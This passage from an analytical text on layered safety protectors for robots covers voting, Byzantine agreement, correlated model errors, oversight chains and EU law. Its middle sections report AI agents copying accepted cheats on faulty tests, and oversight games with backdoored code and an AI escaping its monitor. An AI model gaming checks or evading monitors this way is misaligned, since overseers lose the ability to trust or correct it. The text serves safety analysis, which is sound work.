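Suppose three protectors each judge whether it is safe to drive on. Each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the robot follows the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two protectors are wrong at once. If η is the probability that one protector is wrong, the probability of this is

3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³,

or about 0.03 per cent when η is 1 per cent. The vote is wrong about a thirtieth as often as a single protector.

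A majority isn't always the right threshold, because missing a danger and stopping for no reason do different amounts of harm. The table assumes that each protector misses 1 per cent of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe situations.

| The robot stops if | Dangers missed (%) | Needless stops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| any of the three protectors objects | 0.0001 | 2.97 |
| at least two object | 0.03 | 0.03 |
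| all three object | 2.97 | 0.0001 |

If a robot is safe when it stands still, it makes sense to let any single protector stop it. This requires no vote counting, because each protector can have its own switch in the motors' power supply. Majority voting is more useful when a needless stop could hurt someone, such as when a robot is lifting a patient out of bed.

### When the vote counter can fail

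A majority vote needs a counter, which can also fail and so seems to need its own protector. In *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what happens if every counter is unreliable.

Let ε be the probability that a counter reports the opposite of the true majority. The result is wrong if the majority is wrong and the counter works, or if the majority is right and the counter fails. The new error rate is therefore

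(1 − ε)(3η² − 2η³) + ε(1 − 3η² + 2η³) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Now suppose engineers build three copies of the whole arrangement and feed their results to another counter, then do the same with the new arrangement, and so on. The error rate after each round becomes the η of the next. The table gives two examples, with all error rates in per cent.

| Round | Counters wrong 1% of the time | Counters wrong 20% of the time |
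|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 26.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 30.2 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 33.1 |
| Eventually | 1.03 | 50 |

With good counters, poor protectors become a fairly reliable group. With bad counters, even excellent protectors end up no better than a coin toss.

To find the dividing line, look for error rates that another round leaves unchanged. One is always η = ½. Dividing out that solution leaves

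(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0,

which has the solutions

η = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6ε) / (1 − 2ε))).

If ε is less than 1/6, the quantity under the root is positive, and any error rate that starts below ½ settles at the smaller solution. If ε is 1/6 or more, there is no stable error rate below ½, and repeated voting destroys the information. When ε is 1 per cent, the smaller solution is ½(1 − √(0.94/0.98)), or about 1.03 per cent.

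Unreliable parts can therefore guard one another without an endless chain or a perfect protector at the top. But the error never falls to zero, and in this arrangement it can't fall below ε, because the last counter has nothing after it to correct its mistakes. Von Neumann avoided that limit by carrying each message on a bundle of many lines and counting it as a yes only if nearly all of them agreed. A robot could do something similar with three brakes, each with its own vote counter, provided any two of the brakes can stop it.

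Applying the method to a whole computer is harder, because many of its parts do more than vote. Von Neumann's first general construction required ε to be below 0.73 per cent, and a ten-step calculation would have taken roughly 59,000 parts. He called the procedure impractical before going on to the bundles.

### Robots that send false messages

Von Neumann's parts fail at random. A robot under an intruder's control can do worse by sending different messages to different robots. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) studied this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which generals surrounding a city must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some are traitors.

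Suppose three robots are carrying a heavy beam, and they will drop it unless they all stop or all keep walking. One robot, the leader, sends the order to the two followers, who then compare what they received. The honest followers must always act alike, and they must obey the leader if it is honest.

The leader tells follower A to stop, but follower B then reports that the leader told it to walk. Either B is lying about an honest leader or the leader sent two different orders, and A can't tell which. A has to stop in case the leader is honest. But if the leader did send different orders, B keeps walking for the same reason, and the beam falls.

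A fourth robot solves the problem. The leader now has three followers, who tell one another what they received, and each acts on the majority of the three orders. If one follower lies, each honest follower still has two correct orders out of three. If the leader lies, the three followers are all honest, so they have the same three orders and make the same choice. In general, a group needs 3*m* + 1 robots to withstand *m* liars. The number of messages also grows quickly, from 9 for four robots with one liar to 156 for seven robots with two.

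Engineers generally assumed that three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, proved that a fourth was needed. Three distance sensors are enough when a single protector compares them, because it receives all the readings itself. A fourth machine is needed when several machines must act alike and a faulty one can send different information to each of the others.

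Digital signatures make the problem easier. If the leader signs "stop" for one follower and "walk" for the other, the followers can show each other the signed orders, which prove that the leader lied. Both then follow a default rule, such as stopping, so three robots can withstand one liar. This works only if each robot has its own secret key, so that no other robot can forge the leader's signature.

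Robots that agree can still be wrong. As Lamport and colleagues point out, a faulty sensor may give every computer a meaningless value, and their method ensures only that all the computers use the same value. Four protectors relying on one broken sensor could all wrongly agree that a corridor is empty.

### Two units that check each other

Many robots don't need this kind of agreement, because each protector only has to be able to stop the machine. In the E-Gas design for cars, a separate chip checks the main computer by sending it test questions. Bosch's 2003 patent, *Method and arrangement for the mutual monitoring of control units*, removes the need for that chip by having two control units test each other. One might run the engine and the other the brakes or gearbox. Each can switch off the other's outputs if a reply is wrong. A car already has both units, so this costs less than giving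 each one a monitor.

This circle of protectors can provide some guarantee when one unit has a random fault. A broken unit can't pass the test by reporting that it is healthy, because the other unit checks its answers. The regress argument's third premise, that a circle can't provide any guarantee, is therefore too strong for this kind of fault.

Two units are enough here because they don't have to agree, whereas Lamport's robots needed four. If the two units disagree, one switches the other off. However, a faulty unit may switch off a healthy one. On a robot, an intruder who controlled the motor unit could switch off the brake unit. Spring-loaded brakes would remove that danger, because switching off the brake unit would then stop the robot.

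The circle gives no protection if both units go wrong together. Each might then send wrong answers and accept the other's.

### Faults with a common cause

Even a small chance of failing together can outweigh everything else. Take the earlier example of a controller that develops a dangerous fault 10⁻⁵ times per hour. With a protector tested every 10 hours, the accident rate was about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, on the assumption that controller and protector fail independently. Now suppose that 1 per cent of controller faults also disable the protector, perhaps because a power surge damages both. These alone cause accidents at a rate of

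10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

That is about 450 times the previous total. In the same fleet of 100,000 robots, it means 40 accidents a year instead of one every 11 or 12 years. Testing can't prevent these accidents, because the protector fails at the moment the robot needs it. Extra protectors don't help either if the same surge destroys them all. To get below 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour, designers would have to cut the shared faults from 1 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

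Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Designers can reduce such physical faults by giving the protector its own power supply, sensors and mounting. Shared software mistakes are harder to prevent because every copy of a program has the same bugs.

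### Separate programs with the same mistakes

One remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job and take a vote among the outputs. Engineers were already using pairs of programs when Knight and Leveson ran their experiment. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. In a Swedish railway system, signals turned red when the outputs of two programs differed. These arrangements rely on the programs rarely making the same mistake.

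Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Every student worked from the same description of a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million test cases.

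The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. The students had named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which suggests that the programs failed together because people who work separately still tend to go wrong in the same difficult places.

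Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A recent repeat with AI programmers supports the original finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same task to AI coding agents built on 23 models, in three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million test cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 such cases would be expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake: when they needed the smallest circle around three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

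Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases, while a voting group of three failed on 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 cases. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases, because at least two of their members made the same mistakes.

Testing can't settle whether two very reliable protectors fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. One robot would have to run for 114,000 years to complete a billion hours of operation. A fleet of 100,000 robots would take two and a half years, but people would already be working beside them by then.

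### Language models that agree on the wrong answer

Learned protectors have more in common than separately written programs, since their makers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not make protectors' errors more independent.

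Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, *k* models are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes. However many similar models someone added, the total would never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one set of questions and better on the others, though nobody could have picked it out without knowing the answers.

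Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. In one test, when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous questions, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. But even on questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

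Other subjects give similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote couldn't identify which. Looking for disagreement doesn't solve this because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes, shared, consistent errors leave no contradiction to find.

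Using models from different companies for RoboGuard's planner and protector would probably help only a little, based on Kohli's results. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. None of these experiments involved robots, so the correlation for a household hazard is unknown.

Combining protectors that work in different ways would probably help more than adding protectors of the same kind. If a language model mistakes a child for a doll, a second language model may well do the same. A bumper switch doesn't classify anything, so it would still stop the robot on contact, although that may be too late to prevent an injury.

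### When bad behaviour spreads

Even protectors that make independent mistakes can lose that independence once they have access to one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still cheat, for example by making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

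Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents who saw a cheat there that the automatic check had accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. These agents all ran on one OpenAI model. Other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw one.

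Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could read the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. None of the work was labelled as accepted. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On a second problem, only the planted agent cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

Catching the cheats was not enough to stop this. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record cheated anyway. The record still contained the rejected code, so agents could copy it. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the check had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

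The agents were writing code rather than guarding robots, and cheating let them pass a test that was impossible to pass honestly. A protector under pressure to let a robot finish its work might be in a similar position. If it could read that other protectors had approved a shortcut past a safety rule, it might approve the shortcut too. A group of such protectors would then have no more independent judgement than the first one to approve it.

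To reduce this risk, designers could have each protector record its verdict before it receives any others. The robots carrying the beam have to exchange messages, but these can be short signed votes without the reasoning or code behind them. A fixed protector can't learn bad habits from these messages.

### Chains of overseers

In a chain, a weak system that people trust oversees a somewhat stronger one, which helps oversee a stronger one still. According to the theorem on supervisory towers, no algorithm can certify such a chain in general, but a chain could succeed often enough to be useful. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often.

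They had language models play four games. In each, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something:

- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate:** a judge hears two debaters argue for opposite answers and has to pick the right one.
- **Backdoor Code:** a model hides a flaw in a program, and the Guard inspects the code.
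- **Wargames:** a model plays an AI that is trying to escape from a company, while the Guard plays its monitor.

The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If a Houdini's score in a game is *d* points higher than the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

They also compared each model's skill at the game with its general ability, measured by Elo scores on a public leaderboard. From this they calculated how well a chain would do if its first Guard were 400 points weaker in general ability than the final Houdini. The chain divides the gap into equal steps and succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step. They tried every number of levels from 1 to 20 and kept the best.

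The estimated success rates were 9.4 per cent for Wargames, 10.0 for Backdoor Code, 13.5 for Mafia and 51.7 for Debate. The Debate figure is only slightly above the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin. The rates generally fell further for larger gaps.

These are calculations from single games. Nobody ran a whole chain, and multiplying the steps together assumes they are independent. If every level used similar models, one trick might get past them all.

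Adding a level makes each step easier but also adds a step that can fail. The table applies the same formula to invented games in which 400 extra points of general ability always add 400 points of skill. The Guard's head start is the number of points by which it outscores a Houdini of equal general ability. The other columns give the percentage chance that the whole chain succeeds.

| Guard's head start | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels |
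|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 400 points | 50 | 58 | 52 |
| 800 points | 91 | 94 | 93 |

Extra levels make things worse unless there is a head start, and even then a second level helps only a little. The head start matters far more than the number of levels, so designers should put most of their effort into making the Guard's job easy.

If the protected robot keeps learning, the chain also has to succeed again at every update. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how this risk accumulates. If the overseers have a 1 per cent chance of failing at each monthly update, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50 per cent after ln(½) / ln(0.99), or about 69 months.

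The braking rule gives its protector about as large an advantage as a designer could hope for. Engels and colleagues note that in some games extra intelligence eventually stops helping, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Stopping before a wall is a similar game. Even a more intelligent controller couldn't delay the braking unless it made the distance sensor give false readings or tampered with the protector's chip.

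## Can the chain end with people and the law?

Someone has to choose the numbers in a braking rule, hold the keys that sign its updates and decide what to do when a test fails, and today that is a person. In their Communications of the ACM article, Etzioni and Etzioni give people final authority over both learning machines and the AI Guardians that oversee them, and want every such system to have an off switch. They reason that the people who build and use these machines should have this authority because the law will hold them responsible.

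That fits awkwardly with their main argument for AI Guardians, that learning systems change in ways "no mortal can monitor". If nobody can follow the changes, it isn't clear how the person at the switch would know when to use it.

### The person at the switch

People can help end the chain because they can judge what a robot does without understanding how it has changed. Anyone can see that a robot is pouring bleach into a kettle, but they have to see it in time to stop it. If someone needs one second to notice a danger and press the button, the wheeled robot travels 1.5 metres before it receives the command. It then needs its usual 0.71 metres to stop, for a total of 2.21 metres, about three times the distance it needs with the braking rule.

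People are also bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, a fairly simple protector, while its own software was driving. It relied instead on the person in the driver's seat, who had been looking at a phone. One crash can't establish how often such drivers fail.

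The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), its new law on machinery, takes account of both problems. It directs designers to avoid giving operators "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Most machines must have an emergency stop, but only as a backup to other safeguards.

People have more time in the slow loop, where a robot's software changes over hours or months. Whether they can keep up depends on the number of changes. If 100,000 robots each learned something different every night, and a reviewer needed ten minutes per robot, the maker would need about 2,080 reviewers working eight-hour days. If the whole fleet shared one policy and got a new version every month, a small team could spend weeks on each version. A fixed protector changes even less often, and its rules are short enough to read. The Etzionis' premise is much more convincing for the robot than for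 a fixed protector, and reviewers' time is better spent on the protector.

### A claim on the profits

Economists found the same regress inside companies. When several people carry a piano together, it's hard to tell who isn't lifting, so the firm hires a monitor. But the monitor may also slack off. In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who will monitor the monitor, and answered that the monitor should own the firm's income left after everyone else is paid. If careless monitoring costs the firm $100, the monitor loses $100, so the firm doesn't need a second monitor.

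A robot maker already keeps its own profits, but that gives it a reason to prevent harm only if the harm costs it money. Suppose a separate power supply for the protector would cost $20 per robot, or $2 million for a fleet of 100,000, and prevent 40 accidents a year. Leaving it out is more profitable if the injured people bear the whole cost of the accidents, but costs the company $8 million a year if courts make it pay $200,000 per accident. These figures are invented, but they show why this solution needs liability law.

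### Paying a monitor to find planted mistakes

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) shows how to keep a monitor honest without making the monitor the owner. In the paper's example, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night, but she is too busy to check his work. A flat wage gives Bob no reason to count the money. He could earn a bonus for reporting a mismatch by inventing one, or a bonus for reporting no mismatch without ever looking.

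Rahman's solution is for Ann to take money from the till herself on some nights:

1. Ann decides at random whether to take money, and keeps her decision secret.
2. Bob reports either a mismatch or no mismatch.
3. If Ann took money, she pays Bob only if he reported a mismatch. If she took none, she pays him only if he reported no mismatch.

Bob can't be sure which report will earn his pay unless he counts. Suppose Ann takes money one night in five, and Bob would give up $1 to avoid counting. She pays $2.50 for a correct report of no mismatch and $10 for a correct report of a mismatch.

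| What Bob does | Average pay per night | Average pay minus the cost of counting |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports truthfully | 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $10 = $4 | $3 |
| Always reports no mismatch | 0.8 × $2.50 = $2 | $2 |
| Always reports a mismatch | 0.2 × $10 = $2 | $2 |

Counting is Bob's best choice. Mismatches are rarer, so a correct report of one has to pay more. Otherwise Bob could do well by always giving the more common answer. In Rahman's formula, if counting costs the monitor 1 and μ is the share of nights without a planted mismatch, a correct report must pay at least 1/μ when there is no mismatch and 1/(1 − μ) when there is one. Here those minimums are $1.25 and $5, and at exactly those amounts Bob would be indifferent between counting and guessing. If Ann took money only one night in a hundred, the payment for finding a mismatch would have to be at least $100. Testing less often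 therefore requires larger rewards, and real employers can't raise them without limit.

The regress stops because Ann can check Bob's answer without counting the till. She already has the right answer, as does the chip that tests a car's engine computer. Rahman reports that such arrangements are common. US airport security officials put images of bombs on screeners' X-ray displays, and police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers handed them in.

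In the simple version, if a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob reports a mismatch and loses his pay. This flaw doesn't matter in Rahman's model, because the contracts leave the workers no reason to misbehave. But real hazards will occur alongside the planted ones, so an employer would have to pay safety inspectors for finding both.

Some ways of slacking might escape every possible test. Rahman replies that such slacking does no damage. If Bob had a lazy method whose reports matched those from proper counting in every situation, it would reveal theft just as well. By the same argument, a defect in a protector that no possible test could reveal would never change how well it protects anyone. But engineers can run only a tiny fraction of the possible tests, so a defect that their tests miss may still be dangerous.

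### Planting faults for a machine to find

An engineer can test a protector in much the same way, by sending it a command it should block or by putting a dummy in the robot's path. This works even for hazards that nobody can define exactly. For example, the engineer could tell a household robot to give an uncut blueberry to a doll the size of a one-year-old and see whether the protector blocks the command. If the protector catches the hazard in all of 300 independent tests, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 1 per cent of hazards like those in the tests.

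The wages have no equivalent for a robot protector. Bob counts more carefully because any night might be a test, so the tests improve his work on the other nights too. A braking protector's behavior is fixed, so it does the same thing whether or not anyone tests it. Planted faults can reveal that it has broken, but they can't improve how it works. For the same reason, the engineer doesn't need to keep the tests secret.

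Secrecy does matter for a protector that learns. If its training rewards it for catching planted faults, the reward works somewhat like Bob's pay, but the protector may learn to recognize the planted faults instead of the dangers they stand for. For example, it could become very good at detecting dummies and still miss children. Engineers can make this less likely by basing tests on recordings of real near misses.

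Rahman accepts that the scheme fails if the monitored worker, who has secret instructions to slack, warns the monitor. Similarly, a robot told to misbehave for a test could pass those instructions on to a protector that learns. To prevent this, engineers could insert the bad command on the wire between the controller and the protector, so that the controller has no information about the test. They would need a second way to stop the robot in case the protector let the command through.

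### What European law requires

The EU's machinery regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, treats learning protectors more strictly than fixed ones. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that an independent body must assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Makers of ordinary devices that detect people, and of the logic units that carry out safety functions, can usually do the assessment themselves if they follow European standards that cover all the relevant risks.

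The stricter rule also covers learned safety functions built into a robot, but a learned controller doesn't trigger it if a fixed protector performs all the safety functions. A maker that puts a braking rule on a separate chip may therefore avoid the compulsory outside assessment, while one that uses a language model to write safety constraints probably can't. This gives companies a financial reason to keep learned components out of the trusted base.

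It isn't entirely clear whether the wording covers networks that a maker trains once and then freezes, because they don't evolve after sale. Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial blog, takes the phrase to cover them, but that is only one company's reading. The question matters because many systems that detect people use frozen networks.

The regulation also has rules for the robot's control system:

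- Neither the robot nor its operator may change the safety settings or rules in a way that could cause danger, even while the robot is learning.
- A robot with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct such a robot at all times.
- The system must keep a record of safety software versions for five years and of data on safety decisions for one year.

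The ban on dangerous changes to safety settings is close to a legal requirement to deny the robot write access to its protector. The ban would still let a learned part lower a speed limit, as long as driving more slowly created no new hazard.

Other parts of the law depend on foresight. The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards from the robot's intended evolution, but only those the maker could foresee when it put the robot on the market. A later change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the maker neither foresaw nor planned it. If a maker planned for its wheeled robot to learn to lift heavier loads but overlooked the effect on its brakes, the learning would apparently not count as a substantial modification.

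The law excludes machines designed specifically for military or police use. It also excludes household appliances covered by separate EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, so some home robots may be excluded too.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with human oversight. As adopted, its Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interrupt the system and must be aware that they tend to trust its output too much. This awareness is useful, but the person beside the wheeled robot would still have at most a second to react.

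Article 14 will not apply directly to most robots. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended both laws in July. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that only a few parts of the AI Act now apply directly to machinery. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German workplace safety standards body KAN, reports that this change was contentious for a long time. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to machinery law so that they apply from 2 August 2028. For about 18 months after January 2027, new robots will have to meet the machinery regulation but may not be subject to any direct counterpart to Article 14.

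The July amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for convenience or user assistance. If the new machinery rules use the same test, a company might call a model a mere assistant even though it plans a robot's tasks and refuses dangerous ones. Regulators would need to look at what the robot relies on for safety as well as how the company describes the model.

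Technical standards should fill in the details, but they leave much open for learned safety functions. ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, sets reliability requirements for functions such as protective stops. Those requirements cover breakdowns and careful design, but not how often a trained network mistakes a person for a box.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives non-binding guidance on AI in safety functions. It groups AI technologies by whether engineers can assure them with existing safety methods, with additional methods, or not at all. It also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that has only an indirect effect on safety, or none. One design it discusses uses a conventional supervisor to keep an AI component within safe limits, much like the Simplex architecture.

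### Ending the regress by procedure

Wetzk (2026), in *Epi-Logic*, combines an automatic monitor with human review. The monitor checks whether the assumptions behind an AI agent's decisions still hold. Engineers write these assumptions as conditions that a program can test. For the wheeled robot, one condition might be that its load is light enough for the 0.71-metre braking distance to hold. If the load is too heavy, the monitor looks for another approved set of assumptions, such as one with a braking distance of 1.28 metres. If none fits, it reduces the robot's autonomy, if necessary to zero, and calls a person.

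The monitor itself may be wrong, or someone may have tampered with it. Wetzk accepts that the regress is "not resolved logically" and proposes to end it with procedures. Engineers record the monitor's versions, have testers attack it, and review its alarms. Independent reviewers check its quality, and a person must approve critical changes.

These are sensible precautions, but Wetzk has not tested the design. The procedures also need enough people to carry them out. If a monitor raised one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a fleet of 100,000 robots each working 4,000 hours a year would produce 400,000 false alarms a year. Reviewers could examine a sample, but they would need accident reports and planted faults to find dangers that triggered no alarm.

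Human approval works best when critical changes are rare. Wetzk proposes introducing the monitor in stages. In the first, it only records the alarms it would have raised. Even in the last stage, the system may choose only among sets of assumptions that people have already approved. A reviewer could then spend several days on a new braking distance. If the protector rewrote its rules every night, the reviewer would have to approve most changes without reading them.

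### Who inspects the inspectors?

Reviewers and regulators can be careless or corrupt too, so the regress seems to continue among people. Leonid Hurwicz took up Juvenal's question in his 2007 Nobel lecture and suggested a circle in which A monitors B, C monitors A's monitoring, and B monitors C. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that people in such a circle have some indirect power over their own monitors and so can easily collude.

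A chain of new monitors doesn't solve the problem if neighbours can bribe one another. Strulovici's argument works like this:

1. A monitor who catches someone can accept a bribe to keep quiet. To prevent this, the reward for reporting must be at least as large as the fine that the guilty person would pay.
2. The reward tempts the monitor to make false accusations. The expected fine for a false accusation must therefore be at least as large as the reward. The next monitor won't catch every false accusation, so the fine itself must be larger still.
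3. That next monitor now needs a reward at least as large as the larger fine.

Suppose a false accuser has an 80 per cent chance of punishment. A reward of $100 then requires a fine of at least $125, so the next reward must also be at least $125. After ten more levels the minimum reward is about $1,160, and it keeps growing. Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, nobody in a chain free of bribery will investigate honestly, because each monitor's honesty depends on the honesty of the next.

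The result assumes that monitors have no conscience and that any two neighbours can make a deal. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically. This problem doesn't arise between a robot and a fixed protector such as a braking rule, which can't be bribed, but it does arise among the people who approve the rule's updates.

Adding another layer of inspectors can't remove all doubt about the previous one, but a legislature can decide where the chain of responsibility ends. A country's highest court can make mistakes, yet its rulings are final because the law provides no further appeal. The law can likewise make a company pay for injuries caused by its robots, even if nobody has proved that its inspectors are reliable.

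Blycha and colleagues propose tying every AI system to an identified legal person, such as a company, that answers for the system's actions. They argue that a company can't escape blame just because nobody could predict exactly what its system would do. Under the legal principles they cite, it is enough that the kind of harm was foreseeable. They also point out that under EU product liability law, a product's ability to keep learning after sale is a factor in whether it is defective. Whether companies should be liable even when they took every reasonable precaution is still unsettled.

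Making someone responsible for a robot doesn't make it safe. Compensation can't bring back someone a robot has killed, a bankrupt company may be unable to pay, and an attacker may be out of reach of the courts. Responsibility also has to fall on someone who could have prevented the accident. If the law blamed a worker who had only one second to press the stop button, the maker would have little financial reason to fit better brakes.
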